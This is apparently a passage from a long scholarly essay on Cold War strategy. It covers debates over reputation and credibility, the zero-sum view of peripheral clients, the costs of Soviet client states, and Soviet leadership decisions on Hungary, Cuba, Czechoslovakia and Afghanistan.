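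Critics called this a humiliating retreat and blamed it for Russia's invasion of Ukraine the following year. Harvey and Mitton call it a success. They argue that Syria and Russia gave way because the threat was believable, partly because of earlier American wars against Serbia and Iraq. Their verdict looks weaker now than when they wrote it, because the Syrian government used sarin again in 2017. When the reporter Julia Ioffe asked officials and experts in Moscow about the supposed link between Syria and Ukraine, some did not understand what it was meant to be, according to Fisher.

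If the same event can look like firmness or weakness, a government has some control over how much it damages the state's reputation. McNaughton hoped for this when he listed the special difficulties of South Vietnam as excuses for a failure there. In their 2016 essay, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo similarly advise presidents to publicly leave themselves a way out wherever the American commitment is uncertain.

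### Whether allies want a patron that always fights

Most of this research concerns resolve, but an ally wants to know both whether its patron will defend it and whether its patron will drag it into a war it does not want. A patron can show plenty of resolve and still drag its ally into such a war.

In *What Allies Want* (2020), Iain Henry distinguishes loyalty, which means standing by an ally in all circumstances, from reliability, which means posing little risk of either abandoning an ally or entangling it in an unwanted war. He argues that allies watch how a patron treats its other allies to judge what its behaviour means for their own security. His main case is the first crisis over Quemoy and the other offshore islands, in 1954 and 1955. Several American allies feared that Washington's loyalty to Chiang Kai-shek would start a war with China, so firmer American support for Chiang made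 the United States look less reliable to them.

The Korean War had already given Washington some evidence of this. In June 1950 Acheson thought Europeans were close to panic as they waited to see whether the United States would act, but Fisher reports that British and French officials were worried that the Americans would pull them into a faraway war. Brands and colleagues instead stress the war's effect on a rival, which it could deter even while alarming allies. They cite the historian William Stueck's judgment that Stalin's successors learned from Korea how costly open aggression could be.

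Allies can still care about broken promises. Countries that honour their alliances find new partners more easily and get better terms from them, according to research that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite. But this evidence is about formal commitments to allies, so it supports keeping a treaty with Japan much more directly than it supports fighting a war for a government that Japan would rather see abandoned.

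In August 2021 the United States withdrew from Afghanistan after twenty years of war, and the government it had supported in Kabul collapsed within days. Commentators revived the old prediction that allies everywhere would lose faith. The following spring the Pew Research Center surveyed people in 18 countries, most of them American allies. More respondents thought the United States had handled the withdrawal badly than well, but majorities in most of the countries still called it a reliable partner. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was sending Ukraine weapons, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the withdrawal. It does suggest that more relevant evidence easily outweighed any damage, since Europeans had fresh reason to care about what the United States would do in Europe.

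### The argument over Taiwan

This question now matters most in Taiwan. No treaty obliges the United States to defend the island, though many people, including many Taiwanese, expect it to. American officials and commentators often say that letting China take Taiwan would destroy American credibility throughout Asia.

The political scientist Jennifer Lind disputes this. In work described by Fisher, she argues that American allies in Asia have made clear that they do not want a war in the Taiwan Strait under any circumstances, and that they fear the Americans will one day fight one. If so, a war for Taiwan would be unlikely to reassure them. Brands and colleagues, on the other side of the broader argument, think allies will believe that the United States would run the greatest risks for them only if it has shown that it will run moderate ones. They want Washington to draw red lines more carefully,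 enforce them more vigorously and become known for taking greater risks against its rivals.

Lind's evidence is strong on what allies want before a war, but weaker on how they would react to a Chinese conquest of Taiwan. A government can dread a war over the island and still be badly frightened if China takes it without one. Japan's westernmost island is about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results also give some reason for concern, because retreats over territory had by far the largest effect on later territorial challenges, and China has other territorial disputes with Japan and the Philippines. But their data cover countries that yielded in their own disputes. When a patron declines to fight for someone else's territory, a rival may learn less about how it would defend a treaty ally.

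Brands and colleagues' argument for smaller demonstrations of resolve also has a weakness, because people may disagree about what was demonstrated. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China responded by firing ballistic missiles into the surrounding sea and practising a blockade. Chubb and colleagues note that many foreign observers took this as proof that China would fight for Taiwan. Others pointed out that China had made dire threats before the visit and not carried them out.

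An American promise could also make Taiwan harder to conquer by strengthening the Taiwanese will to resist, whatever Tokyo or Manila thought of it. Experiments in 2025 by Fu and co-authors, which Chubb and colleagues cite, found that the prospect of Americans fighting and dying for Taiwan greatly increased Taiwanese support for resisting an attack. Unlike Quemoy, Taiwan also has great intrinsic value, since it makes most of the world's most advanced computer chips. The case for defending it can rest partly on that value, and so depends less on what other governments would conclude from a retreat.

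### How far lessons travel

Scholars on each side now accept some of the other's case. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), describe recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters. Yarhi-Milo also co-wrote the main statistical study and the conjoint experiment, so these researchers are partly assessing a field they helped to build. Harvey and Mitton, who argue that reputation matters, also accept its limits. They call fighting solely for a reputation foolish and quote Huth's conclusion that there is only weak support for the idea that commitments are strongly interdependent.

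Observers seem to learn most from a past dispute when the rival, the issue and the political conditions that shaped its outcome are similar in the new one. The Soviet observers Hopf studied did not apply the lessons of Vietnam to Europe. Retreats over territory raised the risk of new territorial challenges much more than retreats over other issues did. Jervis and his co-authors recommend asking what a state has a reputation for, since it may be ready to impose sanctions but not to fight, or to fight for a treaty ally but not for a distant client.

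Scholars still disagree about how much a reputation is worth. Schelling thought that the 30,000 Americans who died in Korea had not died in vain, because Moscow learned from their deaths what to expect. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think losses on that scale were easier to justify when repeated confrontations with the Soviet Union were certain. In 2016, when the United States had no comparable rival, they judged such losses far too high. Press would not have accepted them in 1950 either, if reputation had been the only reason to fight. None of these scholars found anything like the general collapse that Rusk predicted in 1965.

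## Counting every change in the periphery as a gain or a loss

Even if a superpower expected no neighbouring state to fall and no observer to doubt its resolve, it could still have fought for a client simply to stop its rival from getting one. This is the zero-sum reading of the Cold War. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, as in poker among friends, where the winners gain exactly what the losers lose.

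In a zero-sum model of the periphery, each superpower gets a payoff of 0 while a small state is neutral. If the state joins a bloc, that bloc's leader gets +1 and the other superpower gets −1.

| The small state is | United States | Soviet Union | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American client | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A Soviet client | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The difference between the two scores moves by 2 when a neutral state joins the Soviet bloc and by 4 when an American client does. A government that counts this way should therefore spend up to twice as much to prevent a defection as to keep a neutral state neutral. It should also see neutrality as a reasonable fallback when its client is losing a civil war, because a neutral government would halve the loss. The United States accepted a neutral Laos in 1962, but it rejected French proposals to neutralise South Vietnam.

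Part of a client's worth in this table comes from keeping it away from the rival. Some states have only this denial value, so a patron wants them only because the rival might otherwise have them. Let b be a patron's gain from having a client, and h the harm it suffers if the rival has the client instead. Keeping the client is worth b + h if the alternative is losing it to the rival, but only b if the alternative is neutrality. Where b is zero for both superpowers, each would do just as well if neither had the state, and both would save the expense of competing for it. The superpowers managed this in Austria in 1955, when all the occupying armies left and Austria declared itself neutral. Neutrality is harder to arrange where each side suspects that the other will come back.

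### Kennan's short list and NSC 68

George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought most states should be left out of the count. As head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff from 1947, he identified five vital centres of power, which Dickinson College's *Containment Doctrine* lists as the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan. Moscow held one of the five, and the American task was to keep it from getting more. USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, explains that Kennan saw the Soviet threat as political and ideological, not military. He therefore wanted to rebuild Western Europe, western Germany and Japan to keep the Kremlin from gaining a preponderance of power in Eurasia. On this view, Laos would barely affect the balance of power, whichever side it joined.

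In January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered a review of American aims. Paul Nitze, who had just succeeded Kennan, led the drafting, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. The National Security Council's resulting report, *NSC 68* (1950), declared that "a defeat of free institutions anywhere is a defeat everywhere". Its example was Czechoslovakia, where the communists had taken full control in 1948. Nitze's group acknowledged that Moscow could already draw on the country's material capabilities, but still counted a loss on an "intangible scale of values" and thought it more damaging than the material loss.

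Nitze's group produced statistics that support Kennan's way of counting. The group put American output in 1949 at $250 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion. The United States made 80 million tons of steel and the Soviet Union 21.5 million, or 28 million with its European satellites. All of Eastern Europe had thus added steel equal to about 8 percent of American production to Moscow's supply, and the states of Indochina made almost none. Nitze's group replied that the Soviet economy was already working near its limit for military purposes, while the United States had hardly begun to mobilise. This is a good argument for American rearmament, but not for defending every small state.

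That further step depended on other premises, one of which was that communist states act as a single bloc. The National Security Council's paper describes a Kremlin that demands total power over all communist parties and all the states it dominates, so a communist victory anywhere would strengthen Moscow. But in the same paper, the Council noted that Yugoslavia's communist leader, Tito, had already broken away, and it expected other satellites to do the same if they felt able to.

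Nitze's group also assumed that gains accumulate. They feared that any substantial further Soviet expansion might leave the rest of the world unable to form a strong enough coalition. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* warns in its conclusions of "gradual withdrawals under pressure" until the United States finds that it has given up something vital. This reasoning answers the objection that no single small state is worth a war, because a long series of small losses might together justify one.

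Whether Moscow's gains in the periphery are dangerous depends on how much each one adds to its power. Suppose Moscow has 30 points and becomes unbeatable at 100, an industrial centre is worth 20 points, and a peripheral state is worth half a point. Moscow could reach 100 by taking four centres or 140 peripheral states, which is more than the number of United Nations members in 1960. At this rate, peripheral gains are dangerous only if they help Moscow take the centres, which requires one of the domino mechanisms or a loss of credibility.

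The remaining premise was that the appearance of momentum is a form of power. Nitze's group thought that the Communist Party, the secret police and the Soviet army together seemed irresistibly strong to many people in the non-communist world. They also thought the Soviet system had to keep expanding and would begin to decay if a superior force stopped it. On this reasoning, every Soviet gain or Western setback was worth more to Moscow than the territory involved. The premise is strongest if frightened states tend to join the stronger side, but Walt found that to be the less common response.

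### Waltz on a world of two great powers

*The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (Waltz, 1988) explained why leaders might count in this way even if it made little sense. Where there are several great powers, each can hope that another will deal with a distant threat. The United States and the Soviet Union had nobody else to rely on, so each paid attention to anything that affected the other. With only two great powers, Waltz wrote, "a loss for one is easily taken to be a gain for the other". The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, could call Czechoslovakia a faraway country of which his people knew nothing in 1938, but Truman could not say this about Korea in 1950.

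Waltz also argued that neither superpower needed small allies for its security. In 1914 Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war, because without it Germany would have been alone in the middle of Europe. In 1956, by contrast, the United States opposed Britain and France when they attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal, and put financial pressure on Britain, without endangering itself. If the United States could safely oppose its two main allies, it could certainly withstand the loss of Laos. Both superpowers were also the size of continents and depended less on foreign trade than earlier great powers had.

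Waltz's point about attention describes how leaders behave without implying that they are right, and his phrase "easily taken to be" allows for error. Judged by his point about small allies, much of what leaders did in the periphery was a mistake. Waltz called it overreaction and considered it the typical error of a world with two great powers. If he is right, the superpowers would have fought over small states whether or not those states were valuable, so the fighting is poor evidence of their value.

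Waltz thought overreaction was less dangerous than the miscalculation he expected among several great powers, because at worst it wastes money on arms and possibly leads to limited wars. Vietnam was one of those limited wars, and millions died in it. Waltz was comparing such wars with the world wars, and he thought that close mutual attention had helped prevent a third. A government can also guard Berlin closely without treating Saigon as equally important, though a defender of the American war in Vietnam might deny it. Kennan's list was a method for setting such priorities, and at Suez the United States had no trouble distinguishing an ally's venture from its own security.

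### China leaves the Soviet bloc

In zero-sum terms, the communist victory in China in 1949 was Moscow's greatest gain of the Cold War. That was a fair description for a while. Within a year or so, Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea with Soviet weapons.

By 1969 Chinese and Soviet soldiers were fighting on their border, and Moscow began a military build-up there that it was still paying for in the 1980s. It also gave aid to Mongolia, which lies between the two countries. NATO's *Soviet Bloc Aid and Arms Deliveries to the Developing World* (1984) estimates that Mongolia received $590 million in net economic aid from the Soviet Union in 1982, a quarter of the Soviet total, and calls it an invaluable buffer against China. China, once Moscow's largest gain, had become a reason to keep an army in the east and support another client, even though Washington had not won China over to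 its own bloc.

The table of payoffs has no row for a communist state hostile to Moscow. Once China acted independently of the Soviet Union, a communist victory could help one communist power and hurt another, as Hanoi's eventually hurt Beijing. Kennan said in 1967 that containment had lost much of its rationale with Stalin's death and the Soviet-Chinese conflict. By then the United States had several hundred thousand troops in Vietnam, partly to prevent China from controlling the country.

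In 1965 it was still not absurd to assume that the communist states formed a single bloc. The Soviet Union and China both armed North Vietnam throughout their quarrel, partly because neither wanted to look less committed to revolution than the other. Their split made little difference to American soldiers, who faced weapons from both countries. It mattered more for what would happen after a communist victory, when the two would no longer have a common enemy in Vietnam.

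### Egypt sends the advisers home

Egypt is a better case for the zero-sum reading, because the Soviet Union lost an important client and the United States gained one. After Israel defeated Egypt in 1967, the Soviet Union replaced almost 80 percent of Egypt's lost aircraft, tanks and artillery within six months and sent more than 5,000 advisers, according to Daigle's *The Russians Are Going* (2004). In 1970 Soviet pilots in Egyptian uniforms flew combat missions against Israel.

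At first, American officials mainly wanted the Soviets out of Egypt. President Nixon insisted that any deal between Egypt and Israel cover the Soviet presence. In May 1971 President Anwar Sadat raised the subject with Nixon's secretary of state, William Rogers, complaining that he had to pay for the Soviets in hard currency and couldn't afford it. He promised that Soviet ground troops would leave within six months of an interim settlement. Rogers answered that the United States could not be friendly while so many Russians were in Egypt. Sadat had reason to exaggerate his discontent to an American, but Egypt's military spending had risen from $718 million in 1967 to $1.26 billion in 1970. Daigle argues that Nixon's suspension of aircraft deliveries to Israel that summer had as much to do with removing the Soviets as with making peace.

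In July 1972 Sadat told the Soviet advisers to leave, although no settlement had been reached. On 18 July the Yugoslav Embassy in Cairo (1972) relayed a Soviet diplomat's account that they had stopped work the day before and would go home as soon as possible. Most histories put their number at 15,000. Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, in History News Network's *Fake history* (2017), dispute that this was an expulsion and call the affair a deception. Naumkin and Kuznetsov (2023) write that Soviet commanders had been pressing for a smaller presence in Egypt well before 1972. If so, Moscow lost less than the word "expulsion" suggests. But Naumkin and Kuznetsov also quote a Soviet recollection that Moscow understood Sadat to be moving over to the Americans.

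Moscow tried to make the departure look routine. Its news agency announced that the forces had "completed their functions", which the CIA (1972) thought was meant to limit the damage to Soviet prestige. Another report by the CIA (1972) described Soviet alarm at rumours that Syria and Iraq would also expel their advisers. Neither had done so, and Iraq's foreign minister arrived in Moscow the day after Sadat's speech to bring a friendship treaty into force. The most visible Soviet setback in the Arab world did not set off a quick series of defections. However, these reports date from the same month, too early to show any slower effect, and Hopf found that Soviet observers did take discouraging lessons from losing Egypt.

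Egypt's change of sides most undermines the premise that gains accumulate. Moscow had been arming Egypt since 1955, yet President Sadat took the country out of the Soviet camp within a few years. This was a real gain for the United States, because Egypt had the Suez Canal and the largest Arab army. Washington did not have to fight for it, because Sadat wanted his territory back and only the Americans could put enough pressure on Israel.

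### Ethiopia and Somalia exchange patrons

For years the United States armed Ethiopia while the Soviet Union armed neighbouring Somalia. In 1974 army officers overthrew Ethiopia's emperor, and the new regime turned to Moscow. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in July 1977 to take the Ogaden, a mostly Somali region. When Moscow sided with Ethiopia, Somalia expelled its Soviet advisers and sought help from Washington. Cuban troops helped the Ethiopians drive the Somali army out in early 1978.

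By the simple count, this exchange changed nothing, because each superpower had one client in the region before the war and one, or at least a candidate, afterwards. But officials in Washington did not treat it as a draw, and Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, later blamed Soviet conduct there for helping to wreck US-Soviet talks on nuclear arms. Their alarm had some basis, since Ethiopia had several times as many people as Somalia, though Moscow also gave up a naval base at Berbera on the Somali coast. Such comparisons require judging what each state is worth, which the simple count leaves out.

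The larger client was expensive as well. NATO estimated Soviet arms deliveries to Ethiopia at about $50 million in 1976, $640 million in 1977 and $480 million in 1978. In return, Moscow got a government that was fighting several rebellions and could no more be friends with Somalia than the previous Ethiopian government could. Ethiopia and Somalia had gone to war even though both governments claimed to be building socialism.

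### What a client costs to keep

So far the count has ignored what it costs to keep a client. Suppose a client yields 1 to its patron but costs 3 to keep, and each superpower suffers a harm of 1 if the other has it. If the patron keeps the client, it ends up with 1 − 3 = −2 and the rival with −1. If the rival takes the client over, these totals are reversed. The rival is worse off for taking the client, and the patron is better off giving it away, even if it cares only about being ahead.

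In general, keeping a client from the rival is worthwhile only when

b + h > c,

where c is the cost of keeping it. With b at 1 and c at 3, the harm h would have to be greater than 2. The game is also no longer zero-sum. The two payoffs add up to −3 if either superpower has the client and to 0 if neither does.

Several studies in the 1980s estimated what Moscow was paying. NATO's *Soviet Economic Relations with Selected Client States in the Developing World* (1982) covers eleven clients outside Europe, and NATO's 1984 report adds Eastern Europe. *The Costs of the Soviet Empire* (1985), by the RAND economist Charles Wolf, also includes covert operations and the war in Afghanistan.

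| Estimate | What it covers | Share of Soviet output |
|---|---|---|
| NATO, 1982 | Eleven clients outside Europe in 1980, $6.3 billion | 0.4 percent |
| NATO, 1984 | Eastern Europe and the developing world in 1981, $27 billion | 2.5 percent |
| Wolf, 1985 | The whole "empire", average for 1971–80 | 3.5 percent |

The figures are rough. NATO's economists later used a much lower estimate of Soviet output, which would raise the 0.4 percent to about 0.6 percent. Wolf's average equals 28 percent of Soviet military spending, which makes the empire look much more expensive than NATO's figures do. A follow-up study, *The costs of the Soviet empire* (Wolf, 1986), found that the costs fell appreciably in the early 1980s but remained substantial.

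Peripheral clients received the smaller part of the $27 billion. About three-quarters went to Eastern Europe, mostly as trade subsidies, and Moscow had strong military reasons for holding that region. But Valerie Bunce argued in *Empire Strikes Back* (1985) that even Eastern Europe had turned from a Soviet asset into a liability. As its governments came to depend on Western markets and loans in the 1970s, they also grew more dependent on Moscow.

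Cuba alone received about half the money that went outside Europe. In 1980 it received more than $3 billion in economic aid, equal to almost a quarter of its economy. Moscow sold Cuba oil at about 40 percent of the world price and paid well above the world price for much of its sugar. Some of this aid was income Moscow gave up by not selling the oil elsewhere, but Moscow also spent scarce hard currency on grain for Cuba, Vietnam and Cambodia.

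None of these studies shows that Cuba cost Moscow more than it was worth, because nobody has put a monetary value on the benefits. Cuban soldiers fought for Soviet clients in Angola and Ethiopia, and Cuba gave Moscow a position close to Florida. NATO's economists accepted that, for Soviet leaders, a client's political value could outweigh any cost. Some of Moscow's other partners covered their own costs. Syria, Iraq and Libya took more than half of the Soviet bloc's arms deliveries in 1982, and developing countries paid cash or used short-term credit for about half of the arms they bought. The cost of supporting clients was the biggest problem with poor, loyal ones that had no other patron.

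A superpower that accepts this logic can hurt its rival by making the rival's client more expensive to support, without taking on the client itself. American weapons for the Afghan rebels had this effect. The CIA estimated that Moscow's yearly spending on the war in 1985 and 1986 was about 50 percent higher than its average over the previous five years.

Moscow did not always treat its rival's involvement as a loss either. In 1980 Angola received about $43 million in Western economic assistance and $4.5 million from the Soviet Union. Soviet officials advised even their closest friends in the developing world to ask the West for economic aid. They seem to have supported Ethiopia's attempts to get it, as long as Ethiopia stayed on their side politically.

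## What Moscow feared to lose in small states

Moscow could tolerate a client taking Western money, but not changing sides. Soviet leaders had no popular image like the row of dominoes and no free legislature to persuade, so the best evidence of their reasons comes from their private meetings. Good records of these meetings survive for Hungary and Afghanistan. For Cuba, the fullest statement of motive is in the memoirs Nikita Khrushchev dictated after his colleagues removed him from power.

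### Hungary, 1956

On 23 October 1956 a demonstration in Budapest turned into an armed revolt, which Soviet troops based in Hungary failed to end. Imre Nagy, a reforming communist, became prime minister. The Presidium, as the Soviet Politburo was then called, first tried to work with him. Malin's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* record that on 28 October the leaders wanted to strengthen the new Hungarian government. Two days later they still preferred not to use force, but on 31 October they decided to use it.

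Khrushchev argued on 31 October, according to notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, that withdrawing Soviet troops from Hungary would give a great boost to the American, British and French imperialists. "They will perceive it as weakness on our part", he said, and go onto the offensive. British and French aircraft had just begun bombing Egypt, which was buying Soviet-bloc arms, and he expected the West to add Hungary to its gains there. He also said the Soviet party would not accept a withdrawal. Rusk made much the same case about Vietnam nine years later.

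The fear that one loss would cause another came up the next day, 1 November. Dmitri Shepilov, the foreign minister, warned that without decisive action things in Czechoslovakia would collapse, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes. Czechoslovak officials had been sending Moscow urgent warnings for days. Only Anastas Mikoyan argued that force would not help and that Moscow should support Nagy's government for another ten to fifteen days. But he too thought Moscow could not let Hungary leave the Soviet camp. Soviet forces attacked on 4 November, and the fighting killed about 2,500 Hungarians and 700 Soviet soldiers.

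It is hard to tell which fear decided the matter, because Malin's notes are terse and several things had changed within about a day. Nagy had publicly raised the possibility of leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance. China had dropped its opposition to an invasion. The attack on Egypt made a retreat look worse, but concern about Western opinion can't have been enough by itself, because the same men had chosen restraint the day before. One of them, Maksim Saburov, objected that an invasion would vindicate NATO.

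Khrushchev also miscounted, because he treated the three Western powers as one team just as they were splitting over Suez.

### Cuba, 1962

Cuba was far from the Soviet border, and Moscow had done almost nothing to bring about Fidel Castro's revolution of 1959, but by 1962 Khrushchev had publicly embraced it. The United States had already tried to overthrow Castro at the Bay of Pigs, and Khrushchev expected another attempt. In his memoirs he recalled thinking that the loss of Cuba would be "a terrible blow to Marxism-Leninism". He feared that other Latin American countries would reject the Soviet Union for having done nothing for Cuba, despite its power, except protest at the United Nations.

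This was a fear about reputation, and as in South Vietnam, much of what was at stake came from a promise. But it does not fully explain why Khrushchev sent nuclear missiles to Cuba that summer and autumn, along with about 42,000 troops. If he had only wanted to deter an invasion, he could have sent the troops alone and relied on them as the Americans relied on their garrison in West Berlin. The missiles also partly offset a large American lead in weapons that could reach the other side's territory. Khrushchev admitted this in his memoirs, but he had good reason to stress the defence of Cuba, the aim he could claim to have achieved.

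Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. He did not consult Castro, who was furious but stayed in the Soviet camp, which supplied Cuba with oil and weapons. No wave of defections followed elsewhere.

### Czechoslovakia and the Brezhnev Doctrine

Alexander Dubček, who became Czechoslovakia's party leader in January 1968, relaxed censorship and promised a freer kind of socialism. Unlike Nagy, he did not try to leave the Warsaw Pact. Soviet leaders worried more that others would copy his reforms, known as the Prague Spring.

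Petro Shelest, the party leader of Soviet Ukraine, which bordered Czechoslovakia, pressed this point with his Politburo colleagues, often writing to them more than once a week and sometimes more than once a day. In memoranda translated by the Wilson Center, he complained of "pernicious effects" in Ukraine and urged decisive action. The communist leaders of Poland and East Germany feared for their own countries. *Deja Vu All Over Again*, a study of the Soviet Union's western borderlands, treats the Kremlin's concern about that region as a key factor in the decision to invade.

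This was a domino theory in which the last domino was the Soviet Union itself. Its most insistent advocates stood to lose their own positions, and a regional party chief had an obvious interest in blaming unrest at home on foreigners. They may have been right, but Brezhnev heard about the danger mainly from people with a reason to exaggerate it.

Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20 August 1968. A few Czechoslovak hardliners had asked for help in two letters, which they wrote in Russian so that Brezhnev would read them promptly. He later used one of them as a formal justification, according to Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Prague Spring, 1968*. He then turned the fear of contagion into a general rule, declaring that a threat to socialism in one socialist state endangered the security of all of them and that this gave Moscow a right to intervene (Seventeen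 Moments in Soviet History, *Brezhnev Doctrine*).

In 1980 and 1981 an independent Polish trade union, Solidarity, won millions of members and challenged the communists' hold on power. On 10 December 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told the Politburo that Moscow should not send troops even if Poland came under Solidarity's control. He was worried about Western sanctions. The Polish government imposed martial law three days later, so Moscow never had to act on his advice. But the minutes suggest that by then there were limits to what the leadership would do to keep a communist government in power, even in Eastern Europe.

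### Afghanistan, from refusal to invasion

In March 1979 a revolt broke out in the Afghan city of Herat, and much of the local army division joined it. The communist government in Kabul, less than a year old, asked for Soviet troops. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* covers three days of argument. On 17 March the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan", because losing it would be a sharp setback for Soviet foreign policy. Andropov agreed, although he expected the world to call the Soviet Union an aggressor. The defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had prepared two plans for sending troops.

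By the next day, the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had spoken to the Afghan president, Nur Muhammad Taraki, by telephone. Taraki admitted that almost nobody supported his government. He wanted Moscow to send Soviet tank crews from Central Asia, disguised in Afghan uniforms. Andropov now said that Moscow could keep the revolution going only with its own troops, and that this was unacceptable.

Gromyko warned that invading Afghanistan would sacrifice détente, the easing of tension with the West, along with the SALT II nuclear arms treaty and Brezhnev's planned meeting with President Carter. He said the nonaligned countries would turn against Moscow and China would get "a nice present", while the Soviet Union would gain a backward country with little weight in world affairs. The Politburo sent free weapons and 100,000 tons of grain, and agreed to pay more for Afghan gas.

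Nobody took back the statement that Afghanistan must not be lost. But Gromyko saw concern about what others would think as a reason to stay out, whereas most of Johnson's advisers had treated it as a reason to fight. As Ball had argued in 1965, a government can damage its standing by intervening as well as by leaving.

Events in Kabul then changed Moscow's thinking. In September Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, seized power, only days after Brezhnev had embraced Taraki in Moscow. In October Amin had Taraki killed, and on 27 October he spent forty minutes alone with an American diplomat, Archer Blood. National Security Archive (2019) identifies the murder and this meeting as what most alarmed Moscow. Early in December, Andropov warned in *Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev* that Amin might shift to the West and that the gains of the Afghan revolution were in danger. He proposed helping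 Afghan exiles to overthrow Amin. He thought two Soviet battalions already in Kabul would probably be enough, with more troops near the border as a precaution.

The plan soon grew. On 8 December Andropov and Ustinov told Brezhnev that the Americans might place short-range missiles in Afghanistan and aim them at Kazakhstan and Siberia. Ustinov insisted on sending 75,000 troops, over the objections of his top generals. On 12 December the Politburo approved the plan without debate. Its resolution, as reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *Situation in “A”* (2016), did not name Afghanistan. Kosygin, who had argued in March against sending troops, was absent, apparently in hospital.

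Moscow also had less to lose than when Gromyko listed the drawbacks in March. The SALT II treaty was in trouble in the US Senate, NATO was about to approve new missiles for Western Europe, and Gromyko's deputy later recalled that Gromyko had given up on relations with Washington.

The fear that Amin would defect had little basis. In August an American diplomat had cabled that Amin had "a semi-psychopathic desire to humiliate and revenge himself against the United States". Blood found him friendlier, but wondered whether the Soviets had coached him. After the invasion, Washington similarly misjudged Moscow's motives. Zbigniew Brzezinski told Carter that Moscow was pursuing an old dream of reaching the Indian Ocean, but the Soviet documents are about stopping the Americans from gaining a base.

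In *Politbiuro Report on Afghanistan*, dated 31 December, Andropov, Gromyko, Ustinov and another colleague cited the gains of the revolution and Soviet national security as the official reasons for intervening. They also complained about Amin's confidential meetings with the Americans, but did not say that other clients would lose faith if Moscow stood aside. The report is not candid; it credits Afghans with overthrowing Amin, although Soviet special forces had stormed his palace and killed him. But it agrees with Andropov's private memorandum that the main danger was a neighbour going over to the other side, which is a zero-sum fear rather than a fear about reputation.

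### The Chinese audience

Soviet leaders also had to consider what other communists thought of them. From the late 1950s China competed with the Soviet Union for leadership of the communist movement, and often accused it of timidity. Pomar, Stoner and colleagues discuss this rivalry in *Book Review Roundtable*, which reviews *To Run the World* (2024), the historian Sergey Radchenko's study of Soviet foreign policy. Moscow backed China over Quemoy in 1958 but thought China was being reckless, and it angered Beijing by staying neutral when China fought India. When Khrushchev took his missiles out of Cuba, the Chinese said he had caved in to the imperialists. Khrushchev thought the quarrel had little to do with doctrine and said the Chinese simply wanted to play "the first fiddle".

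This gave Moscow a reason other than deterring the United States to help distant revolutions. If Vietnamese or African revolutionaries thought the Soviet Union timid, they could turn to Beijing instead. Moscow could therefore lose influence by retreating even if Washington drew no conclusions from the retreat. Hopf found that Soviet leaders themselves drew few conclusions about the Americans. In Radchenko's account, Brezhnev and Kosygin used the war in Vietnam to strengthen their claim to lead the socialist camp after they took over from Khrushchev in 1964.

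But Moscow could alarm Washington by satisfying Hanoi or Havana, and its deals with Washington could look like betrayal to its allies. When Brezhnev posed with Nixon in 1973, some people in Eastern Europe thought he had joined forces with American imperialism.

By the time of the Afghan war, China's pressure on Moscow had changed direction. In 1979 the Politburo believed that China was helping to arm the Afghan rebels. In the 1980s China demanded that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan before relations could return to normal.

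### Recognition as America's equal

Radchenko argues that Soviet leaders wanted recognition above all, so his theory is about prestige more than a reputation for resolve. He thinks a state's claim to greatness counts for little until another power of sufficient standing accepts it, and for Moscow that power was mainly the United States. Washington could grant this recognition by treating the Soviet Union either as a partner or as its chief enemy.

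When a ceasefire broke down in the Middle East war of October 1973, Brezhnev proposed that the two superpowers send troops to Egypt together, and said he might have to consider acting alone if Nixon refused. American officials put US forces on nuclear alert. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat, later maintained that Brezhnev had meant no threat and thought he was acting in the spirit of détente.

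The reviewers admired Radchenko's book but thought it left too much out. Kathryn Stoner asks why Moscow would have supported liberation movements in very poor countries unless its leaders wanted to show that communism worked. Carol Saivetz points out that Soviet leaders used the language of Marxism-Leninism among themselves, as Andropov did in his memorandum on Afghanistan. She adds that Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, called the motive for the invasion ideological. Radchenko replies that Russia still competes for influence in Africa, through mercenaries such as the Wagner Group, with no communist model to promote. Great powers can therefore compete without an ideology, but ideology may still have influenced them when they had one.

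Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, is the hardest case for the theory. Stoner doubts that a leader who gave up so much abroad can have been seeking parity with the Americans. Radchenko answers that Gorbachev wanted the Soviet Union to be great as a moral power, and quotes him telling the Politburo how much respect Soviet peace initiatives had won. He may be right about Gorbachev, but if both an invasion and a withdrawal can be bids for recognition, the theory can't predict which one Moscow will choose. In March 1979 the hope of a summit with Carter was a reason to keep troops out of Afghanistan. To explain the invasion that December, Radchenko needs another reason, such as the fear that Amin would defect.

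Snyder (1988), in *The Gorbachev Revolution*, traced much of the Soviet Union's zero-sum thinking to domestic interests, whereas Waltz had traced such thinking to a world of two great powers. Stalin had built a militant party and a huge arms industry to industrialise the country quickly. Once the country was industrialised, both kept exaggerating the foreign threat to justify their privileges. Brezhnev satisfied them by building up the armed forces and supporting revolutionaries in the Third World. Snyder thought a new leader could defeat these interests. By the time he wrote, even Soviet officers were describing revolutionary progress in the Third World as slow and reversible.

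### Leaving Afghanistan

Minutes in the Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016) show that by early 1983 the Politburo was discussing a possible withdrawal. Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, said Moscow was fighting American imperialism in Afghanistan and could not back off.

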